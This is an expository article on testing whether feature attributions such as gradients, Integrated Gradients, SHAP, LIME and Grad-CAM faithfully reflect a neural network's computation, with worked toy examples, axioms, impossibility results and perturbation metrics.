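# Testing whether feature attributions are faithful to a neural network, and what agreement with its latent geometry can show

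## What a feature attribution says and what makes it faithful

A feature attribution gives each of a model's input features a score for how much it contributed to one output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a loan application. The model is usually a neural network, a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic whose weights are learned from examples. Nobody can tell why a network produced an output by reading its millions of weights, and the reason is sometimes a bad one. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe image classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by a metal token in the X-ray. High scores on the watermark's pixels would reveal the fault, provided the scores were correct. Checking the scores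 is hard because there is seldom a list of correct ones to compare them with.

A model is a function f from an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) to a single number, such as the score for the class "horse", and an attribution is a vector of d numbers φ₁, …, φ_d, one for each feature. Most methods also need a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For images, the baseline is often an all-black picture. Many methods are designed so that φ₁, …, φ_d add up to f(x) − f(x′), which makes each φᵢ one feature's share of the difference between the two outputs.

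### How the main methods compute the scores

The gradient is the attribution method that needs the least computation. It scores feature i by the partial derivative of f with respect to x_i, the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes by a tiny amount. Where the output has levelled off, the derivative is near zero, even for a feature that moved the output a long way before that point. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the features, this gives weight times value, exactly what each feature added to the output.

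Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gets round the levelling-off by collecting gradients all the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to exactly f(x) − f(x′), though in practice software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

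The Shapley value dates from 1953 and comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For attribution the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest take baseline values. Writing N for the set of all d features, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

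The bracketed term is the change in v when feature i joins the features already in S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before i when all d features join one at a time in random order, so the Shapley value is the average change over all orders. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a framework for estimating these values with a feasible amount of computation.

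LIME makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Occlusion is simpler. It replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a reference value and uses the drop in the output as the score.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of activations that shows where in the picture its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over the grid. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to cover the picture as a heat map.

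### Convincing and correct are different things

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation looks right to a person, regardless of what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes NLP researchers for repeatedly confusing the two and argues that this is dangerous. In its example, a judge receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual reasons. The worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but is wrong about the program.

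Useful explanations need not be faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Building this explainer would require already knowing which answers are right, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will also improve people's results.

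Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness must not involve human judgement of the explanation. If people could tell by looking that an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out testing faithfulness against human-provided labels, because such labels record what the model should do, and a model can base its answer, right or wrong, on evidence no person would consider.

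Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which heat maps are convincing but demonstrably wrong. They took a version of VGG16, a standard image classifier, and fixed at zero all the weights leading from the lower 9 of the 14 rows of its last convolutional layer to the layers after it. Units in the remaining rows draw on sizeable patches of the image, so part of the lower image can still affect the output, but the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no effect. After training, the network had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

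The team then assembled 200 pictures with one animal above another of the same kind, the lower animal mostly inside the dead strip. Half were spliced photographs and half came from an image generator. To measure how much of each map fell in the strip, they divided the Euclidean norm of the map inside the strip by the norm of the whole map. The correct score is zero, and an evenly bright map would score about 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the spliced photographs and 21.6% on the generated pictures. EigenCAM, a related method that takes its weights from the principal components of the feature maps, scored above 50% on both sets, worse than an evenly bright map. Someone who saw a heat map highlighting both animals would reasonably conclude that the network had used both.

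Draelos and Carin had traced the fault to Grad-CAM's averaging step. Suppose a feature map has only two cells, with activation 1 in the upper cell and 4 in the lower, and the gradients are 2 and 0 because the lower cell does not affect the class score. The map contributes 2 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2 to the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1, multiplies both activations by that average and returns 1 and 4, so it highlights the lower cell most even though that cell contributes nothing. HiResCAM, the variant Draelos and Carin proposed, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and returns 2 and 0. On the masked VGG16, HiResCAM avoided Grad-CAM's error and left the dead strip completely dark. But its maps were incomplete, because they also left dark the lowest 61% of the picture, much of which can affect the output.

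### Encoder, head and a network with two features

Taimeskhanov and colleagues could place their block where they did because one can cut a network in two at any hidden layer. The encoder is the part up to the cut, and the head computes the output from that layer, so that f(x) = head(encoder(x)). The vector of activations that the encoder produces for an input is that input's latent representation at the chosen layer. Draelos and Carin similarly describe a convolutional network with one final layer as a feature extractor followed by a regression. The regression is a weighted sum and easy to interpret, so the difficulty is in interpreting the feature extractor.

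A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(10\,x_2), \qquad y = h_1$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network has two input features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, so there are four possible inputs. The encoder turns (x₁, x₂) into (h₁, h₂), and the head gives h₁ a weight of 1 and h₂ a weight of 0. The feature x₂ has ten times the effect of x₁ on the latent representation but no effect on the output.

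Consider two rival attributions for it, P = (x₁, 0) and Q = (0, x₂).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Latent representation (h₁, h₂) | Output y | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 10) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

With (0, 0) as the baseline, two ordinary requirements are enough to show that P is correct and Q is wrong. One is an axiom in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which says that an input that does not affect the output should get a score of zero, so the score for x₂ must be 0. The other is that the scores must add up to the output minus the baseline output, which is x₁ − 0, so the score for x₁ must be x₁. Only P meets both requirements. Few real networks allow such a clear answer. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value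 and occlusion all return P here. For example, at (1, 1), the Shapley scores are 1 and 0 because adding x₁ raises the output by 1 whether or not x₂ is already present, and adding x₂ never changes it.

Q still follows a feature that the encoder represents strongly, so it is not a random guess. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property off the latent representation, would recover x₂ from h₂ without error. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a model may make no use of a property even when a probe recovers it perfectly. The two-feature network is such a model, so it is a hard case for latent agreement, the practice of scoring attributions by how well their arrangement matches the distances among latent representations.

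### Two readings of "what the model computes"

The definition of faithfulness depends on the phrase "what the model actually computes", which people use to mean two things. It can mean the function that maps each input to an output, regardless of what happens in between, or the sequence of internal steps that turns the input into the output.

Much of the theory of attribution uses the first reading. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the axiom of implementation invariance, under which an attribution may depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs, not on the architecture. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy this axiom, but layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network one layer at a time, does not.

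Jacovi and Goldberg describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, which seems closer to the second reading. But they found that many of the tests researchers use rely on what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. If that assumption holds, the two readings are equivalent. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption but leave its merits for later discussion.

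It fails for very small networks. Here is one that gives the same output as the two-feature network on all four inputs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 10\,x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(10\,x_2)$$

At (1, 1), its two hidden units have the values 11 and 10, and the output is 1. The output stays 1 when x₂ changes from 1 to 0, as in the two-feature network. On the first reading, the two networks compute the same thing and P is right about both.

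If we set the second hidden unit to zero, the two-feature network still outputs 1. The other network outputs 11, because x₂ passes through both of its hidden units and normally cancels out. Attributing zero to x₂ is therefore correct for that network's outputs but omits much of its internal computation. On these inputs, changing x₂ and observing y can't reveal the omission, but editing the hidden layer can. Claims about a network's internal steps therefore need a different kind of test from claims about its inputs and outputs.

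### Faithful with respect to which changes?

Even the input-output reading is too loose unless it specifies which inputs count. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives the example of a credit model trained on data in which most members of one ethnic group have low incomes. The model may have learnt to give everyone in that group a low score. A simple stand-in model, like those LIME fits, could match its outputs well using income alone. The resulting attribution would give ethnicity no weight, and the credit model would look unbiased. The two models would differ when ethnicity changes and income stays the same, but the data seldom contain such cases.

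Whether a feature pushes the output up or down can also depend on how much the feature changes. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a one-feature classifier that outputs the logistic function of x², as an anomaly detector might. At x = −0.5 the output is about 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, but raising x to 1 increases it to about 0.73, so no single sign is right for both changes. They therefore require a score to have the right sign only within some small neighbourhood of the input, which leads them to recommend the gradient for smooth models on continuous data. Removing a feature altogether is a much larger change, so a score that meets this requirement may still have the wrong sign for removal.

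Madsen and colleagues, a team at Guide Labs, which builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start, put the choice of change into the definition itself. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement: the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance. If Δy is the change one observes on running the altered model or input, and Δ̂y is the change one works out from the scores alone, without that second run, agreement requires

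$$|\Delta y - \hat{\Delta} y| \le \xi$$

The other condition is validity, which requires that training covered the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them. An image with a grey square pasted over it is off-distribution for a network trained only on whole photographs, and the network's response to it may have little to do with the role the covered pixels play in an ordinary picture.

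An intervention in this scheme can change an input, for example by masking a word, or a latent variable, for example by editing an activation. Each of the two readings of "what the model computes" therefore corresponds to a different family of interventions.

For the two-feature network, let the family be "set one feature to 0". Validity holds if training covered all four inputs, because setting a feature to 0 in any of them gives one of the same four. At (1, 1), P predicts that removing x₁ will lower the output by 1 and that removing x₂ will not change it. Both predictions are exact, and P's predictions are also exact at the other three inputs, so P is faithful with ξ = 0. Q makes the opposite predictions at (1, 1), and each is off by 1. Q is also wrong at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and is correct only at (0, 0), where there is nothing to remove. A tolerance large enough to accept Q would be useless,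 because y always stays between 0 and 1.

But if the family of interventions is changed to "set both features to 0" and the only input considered is (1, 1), Q correctly predicts a fall of 1. A claim that an attribution is faithful therefore means very little unless we know which interventions it is based on.

Some families are also too easy for some methods. Occlusion scores are the observed effects of removing one feature at a time, so they agree perfectly with the family of single-feature removals, whatever the model. Removing several features at once does test them. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two features and both are 1, occlusion gives each a score of zero because removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers the output by 1.

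Jacovi and Goldberg observed that nearly every study of faithfulness ended by finding a counterexample and declaring some method unfaithful. They expected this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something somewhere. They wanted degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space, so that people could judge whether a method was faithful enough for a given purpose. The tolerance ξ lets us state the degree, but the user must still decide how large an error is acceptable.

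Validity is the more debatable half of the definition, and it is better understood as a condition on the evidence for faithfulness than as a part of faithfulness itself. Guide Labs trains its own model by masking words, so masked inputs are ordinary for that model and the condition suits it well. Most networks have had no such training, so their attributions fail the definition for any family that blanks out parts of the input, however good the scores are. Suppose training had covered only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Setting x₂ to 0 in the second input gives (1, 0), which is new to the network, so P no longer qualifies as faithful for that family, although it still describes the formula y = ReLU(x₁) correctly. We can confirm that P is right by reading the network's three lines of arithmetic, but for a large network the altered runs may be the only evidence. If those runs are off-distribution, close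 agreement between prediction and observation could come from the way the network extrapolates.

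## What theory proves about attributions, and why there is seldom a correct answer

When an altered input produces a surprising output, the cause could be the input, the model or the attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could think of no experiment that distinguished these causes, so in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* they listed properties that any correct attribution should have and looked for a method that has them all.

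### The axioms

Write φᵢ(f, x, x′) for the score of feature i, given the model f, the input x and the baseline x′. Completeness is the familiar requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(f,x,x') = f(x)-f(x')$$

Sensitivity has two parts. If x and x′ differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φᵢ must not be zero. The second part is the rule that excluded Q for the two-feature network: φᵢ must be zero if f does not depend on feature i. In symbols, implementation invariance, under which only the mapping from inputs to outputs counts, is

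$$f(z)=g(z)\ \text{for all } z \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(f,x,x')=\phi_i(g,x,x')$$

The plain gradient fails the first part of sensitivity wherever the output has levelled off. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the only feature gets no credit.

Two further axioms narrow the choice. Linearity requires the scores for the model a·f + b·g to be a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g. Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them leaves the function unchanged and they have the same value as each other in both the input and the baseline.

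Even so, different methods can satisfy these axioms. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from baseline to input, but many other paths are possible. Take f = x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). On a path that goes first to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the output stays at 0 while x₁ rises, then climbs to 1 while x₂ rises, so the scores are (0, 1). The opposite order gives (1, 0), and the straight line gives (0.5, 0.5). All three paths satisfy every axiom above except symmetry, which only the straight line satisfies here.

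Sundararajan, Taly and Yan claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* showed that the claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes extra demand never lowers the total cost, but raising an input to a network can lower its output. Methods that use paths that double back satisfy the same axioms and can give a negative score to a feature that never lowers the output. Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, repairs the claim, but the axioms still allow every average over paths that do not double back.

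The Shapley value is such an average, taken over all the paths that switch on one feature at a time, and it also respects symmetry. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), it gives each feature 0.5, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The symmetry axiom does not apply here, because the features have different values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan themselves thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

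### AND and OR

Much simpler disagreements arise as soon as two features interact. On inputs of 0 and 1, the function x₁x₂ is AND and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is OR. Both output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1).

| Question about each feature at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0) | Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the output fall if this feature alone goes to 0? | Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| How fast does the output change if this feature alone moves slightly? | Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
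| How far does the output rise if this feature alone joins the baseline? | Adding one feature | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| What is this feature's share of the total rise from 0 to 1? | Shapley value, Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

For AND, the partial derivatives are x₂ and x₁, both 1 at this input, and occluding either feature lowers the output to 0. For OR, the derivatives are 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁, both 0, and occluding either feature leaves the output at 1, as with the larger of two features. The Shapley score averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second, which gives each feature (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for AND and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for OR. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the diagonal, where it rises from 0 to 1 for AND and falls from 1 to 0 for OR, so it also gives each feature 0.5 in both cases.

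None of these numbers is wrong. The occlusion scores violate completeness, since they add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, but they correctly describe how removing one feature changes the output. Completeness is necessary only when the goal is to divide up a total. A doctor cannot learn from the shares whether the diagnosis would have been different without one symptom, because the shares are the same for AND and OR, while removing a symptom changes the diagnosis only for AND.

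The two-feature network does not have this problem because its features do not interact. For any model of the form f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all give feature i the score gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ). When features interact, there is no ground truth until someone specifies what the attribution should measure, even for models built to have a known answer.

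### The baseline is part of the question

Changing the baseline changes the scores even when the function, the input and the method stay the same. For AND at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0). From (1, 0) they give (0, 1), since only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input, and from (0, 1) they give (1, 0). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but AND is exactly zero at all three baselines, so their advice does not determine which one to use.

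For photographs, the usual baseline is an all-black image. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with this baseline every black pixel gets a score of zero, even the pixels of a blackbird that the network recognised by its colour. Researchers have also tried averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, using blurred or noisy images as baselines, and averaging over training images, but each of these methods compares the input with something different.

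When the baseline is a whole distribution of inputs, there is a further choice. Let x_S be the values of the features in S, and X a random input. As Sarpong and Commey set out, the output "when only S is present" can mean either of these:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

The marginal version draws the absent features without regard to those present, so it can produce combinations that never occur. The conditional version draws only combinations that fit the features present. The two versions agree in general only if the features are independent.

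Suppose that half the inputs to the two-feature network are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so that x₂ always equals x₁. On these inputs, y = x₁. At (1, 1), the marginal version gives v(∅) = 0.5, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0.5 and v({1, 2}) = 1, so the Shapley scores are (0.5, 0). Under the conditional version, knowing x₂ also tells us x₁, so v({2}) rises to 1 and the scores become (0.25, 0.25). The conditional scores credit x₂ even though the network ignores it, but they correctly measure how much each feature tells us about the output, which depends on both the data and the network.

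### What one can infer from a score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods and models, a positive score is not guaranteed to be even a clue that raising the feature would raise the output.

They imagine someone who sees only the attribution and must decide between two accounts of how the output varies as feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value. An applicant who wants a loan may need to know whether the output rises or falls with a certain figure. An engineer may need to know whether a watermark has some effect or none. A test h turns the attribution into a probability of choosing the second account. Let F⁽⁰⁾ be the set of models for which the first account is true and F⁽¹⁾ the set for which the second is. Bilodeau and colleagues grade the test by its worst case in each set:

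$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in F^{(0)}}\big[1-h(\phi(f))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in F^{(1)}} h(\phi(f))$$

A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. (Sensitivity here is the statistical term and has nothing to do with the axiom.) Someone who ignores the attribution and picks the second account with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, so the two add up to 1. This is what "random guessing" means in the theorem, which shows that no test does better:

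$$\mathrm{Spec}+\mathrm{Sens}\le 1$$

The theorem has three conditions. First, the method must be complete, and when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, it must score each feature as if its function stood alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet this condition. Second, the baseline must put some weight on values of feature j more than δ from the present one, and a single training example can be enough to do so. Third, the class of possible models must include functions that match either account near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this third condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the common methods do reveal how the output behaves.

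The proof uses completeness, which with one feature requires the score to equal f(x) minus the baseline output, whatever the slope at x. Take the input x = 2, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.5. Model A follows x/3 up to 1.5 and then x − 1. Model B follows x up to 1.5 and then 3 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get a score of 1, yet near the input A rises and B falls. Changing the function near the baseline can produce any score without changing its behaviour near x. A test that uses only the scores must choose the second account with the same probability p for A and for B, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p. For more features, Bilodeau and colleagues use models that depend on feature j alone.

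The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always detects whether a feature matters, while the complete methods do not guarantee this. The gradient is therefore the better method for this question, even though it fails the axioms.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee. The infimum runs over every model in the class, so a rule could be right about nearly all the networks people train and still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues address this by averaging over simple curves such as ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. If the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the score and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of these curves. Their proposition puts the figure between 25% and 50% for a wide range of baselines, but it does not hold for all of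 them. A single baseline at 0.9 meets the stated condition, yet the signs disagree for only about 1% of the curves.

Their experiments are better evidence about trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved single features by up to 10% of their range to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case at predicting the direction of change and identifying the features with the largest effects. Gradients and LIME often did much better on the tabular data. On images every method was near chance, but the features there were single pixels, and people usually read a heat map by regions.

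SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy every axiom the theorem assumes, so Sarpong and Commey misstate it when they describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict of that kind, showing that rankings of strongly correlated features cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its proof starts from the observation that equally good models can rely on different features, so the result is more relevant to choosing among models than to explaining a single one.

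The way out that Bilodeau and colleagues offer is to state the task exactly and then query the model. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the change in a feature, and that the aim is to detect whether moving the feature by up to δ can change the output by ε or more. Trying n random values never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

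With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries give a 92% chance of at least one success. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The same smoothness assumption does not help SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Querying the model works, but it gives a direct answer to one question instead of an attribution.

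### Attributions as local fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain the disagreements in another way. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model g to the network f around the input x₀ and report its coefficients:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here ξ is a random change to the input, Z is the distribution it comes from, and ℓ measures the mismatch between the outputs or gradients of f and g. The methods differ mainly in Z, which sets the neighbourhood over which they fit g to f.

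| Neighbourhood | Methods |
|---|---|
| Small random changes to every feature | SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies), C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise), and the gradient as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| The whole input scaled towards zero | Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input as the scaling shrinks to nothing |
| Some features switched off | LIME, KernelSHAP (the sampling version of SHAP) and occlusion, each with its own weights |

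The scheme does not cover Grad-CAM, but it explains the AND scores of the methods it does cover. The gradient fits a plane to the surface at (1, 1), where the slopes are 1 and 1, while Integrated Gradients uses the average slope for the entire diagonal.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem: however well a simple model fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least the distance from f to the nearest simple model. For AND and linear models, this distance is 0.25. To see why, let e(x₁, x₂) be f minus a linear model at each input. Since f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) is 1 for AND and 0 for any linear function, e(1, 1) − e(1, 0) − e(0, 1) + e(0, 0) must be 1. At least one of the four errors therefore has a size of 0.25 or more. The model −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ has an error of exactly this size at every input. The theorem guarantees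 only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and the inputs in it may not matter to anyone.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the model when the model is linear. For f = 3x₁ at x₁ = 2, the gradient returns the coefficient 3, while occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline return 6. They therefore favour the gradient and related methods for continuous data. But 3 is the correct rate of change and 6 is the correct contribution, so this criterion also depends on which quantity one wants to know. They have a stronger argument against switching features on and off when the data are continuous. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so occlusion finds no effect at x = 1, even though the slope there is −π.

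Han and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 health and economic figures. For 100 inputs, they altered the features each method had ranked lowest and scored the method higher the less the prediction changed. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The ranking of methods therefore depended on how the experimenter chose to alter the features, and infidelity, a widely used error score for attributions, depends on a similar choice.

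### Does a narrower question restore a unique answer?

Potyka and colleagues require scores to be proportional to the change in output when a feature changes. They prove that any method meeting this requirement either matches the gradient or relies on a worse approximation of the model. Like their rule about signs, this requirement holds only near the input, and the score does not indicate how near. For their classifier based on x², the region where the score is reliable shrinks towards nothing as x approaches 0. For OR at (1, 1), the unique answer is (0, 0), which is correct for tiny changes but does not help explain why the output is 1.

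One could also narrow the question to inputs that really occur. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues for this in forecasting, where successive values are strongly correlated. Its two criteria apply to scores averaged over the data. Models that agree on all the data must get the same scores, and an input must score zero if it has no bearing on the forecast once the other inputs are known.

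Conditional SHAP can credit an earlier value x₁ that the model does not use, merely because x₁ helps to predict the later value x₂. This happened with the two-feature network above. The paper is wrong to claim that marginal SHAP does the same. Marginal SHAP gives an unused input zero, and the paper's own experiment reports 0.00 for KernelSHAP in this case.

The arithmetic in its other example is correct. Throughout the data x₂ = δx₁, where δ is now just a fixed number, and the two models are βx₂ and βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). They give identical predictions on the data, but the gradient for x₁ is 0 in the first and −γδ in the second. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one wants to know about the model's formula or only about its predictions on such data. The paper's remedy also fails here. Each input determines the other, so once one is known, the other adds no information about the prediction.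 Both must therefore score zero, even though the prediction varies from case to case.

Even a unique answer may tell us very little. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with the models that someone considers possible and that give the observed output, then keeps only those that would have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its members are less able to fit random labels. Suppose the candidates are AND, OR and y = x₁, which all output 1 at (1, 1). Shapley scores of (0.5, 0.5) eliminate y = x₁ but do not distinguish AND from OR.

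Gradients and SHAP can be uninformative when the set of candidate models is large. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, because altering a function in a tiny region around a point can give it any slope there. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when limits on slope and curvature are known, and SHAP does when the trees are shallow. A developer could therefore make an explanation informative by disclosing such limits, or by certifying that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions the explanations are meaningless for auditing. That seems too strong for neural networks in general, because a trained network isn't an arbitrary differentiable function. But the smoothness of a particular network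 around a particular input has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the axioms.

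## Tests that change the input and watch the output

Perturbation tests run a network on altered versions of an input and compare the changes in its output with those expected from the attribution scores. If an attribution gives one word most of the credit for an output, removing that word should change the output a lot, and removing a word with a score near zero should barely change it.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

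Suppose we rank the d features from the highest score to the lowest. Write x₋ₖ for the input with its top k features set to baseline values, and x₊ₖ for the input that keeps only its top k features and has baseline values everywhere else. Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2018, average the output over k:

$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{-k}),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{+k})$$

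Each average is the area under a curve of the output against the number of features removed or restored. If the ranking puts the influential features first, the output falls early as features are removed, so the deletion score is low, and recovers early as they are restored, so the insertion score is high.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for language tasks. They use a single k, and the top k words form what ERASER calls the rationale:

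$$\mathrm{Comp}=f(x)-f(x_{-k}),\qquad \mathrm{Suff}=f(x)-f(x_{+k})$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output falls when we remove the rationale from the input, and sufficiency is how much it falls when we keep only the rationale. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

All four scores depend only on the order of the features, so they cannot distinguish the attribution (1, 0) from (1, 0.99). Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests the sizes of the scores. Let u be a random vector of amounts to subtract from the features. Then

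$$\mathrm{Infid}=\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\big(u\cdot\phi-[f(x)-f(x-u)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here u·φ = u₁φ₁ + … + u_dφ_d is the drop in the output predicted from the scores, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, so the scores must be per unit of change. For f = 3x₁ at x₁ = 2, the gradient, 3, passes the test, but the contribution, 6, fails unless it is first divided by 2.

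At the input (1, 1) in the two-feature network, let u be (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so that each run sets one feature to 0. The attribution P = (1, 0) predicts the change in output exactly in both cases, while Q = (0, 1) is off by 1 each time, so their infidelities are 0 and 1. The other four scores are also better for P, with k = 1 for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Score at (1, 1) | Better when | P | Q |
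|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | low | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insertion | high | 1 | 0.5 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | low | 0 | 1 |
| Infidelity | low | 0 | 1 |

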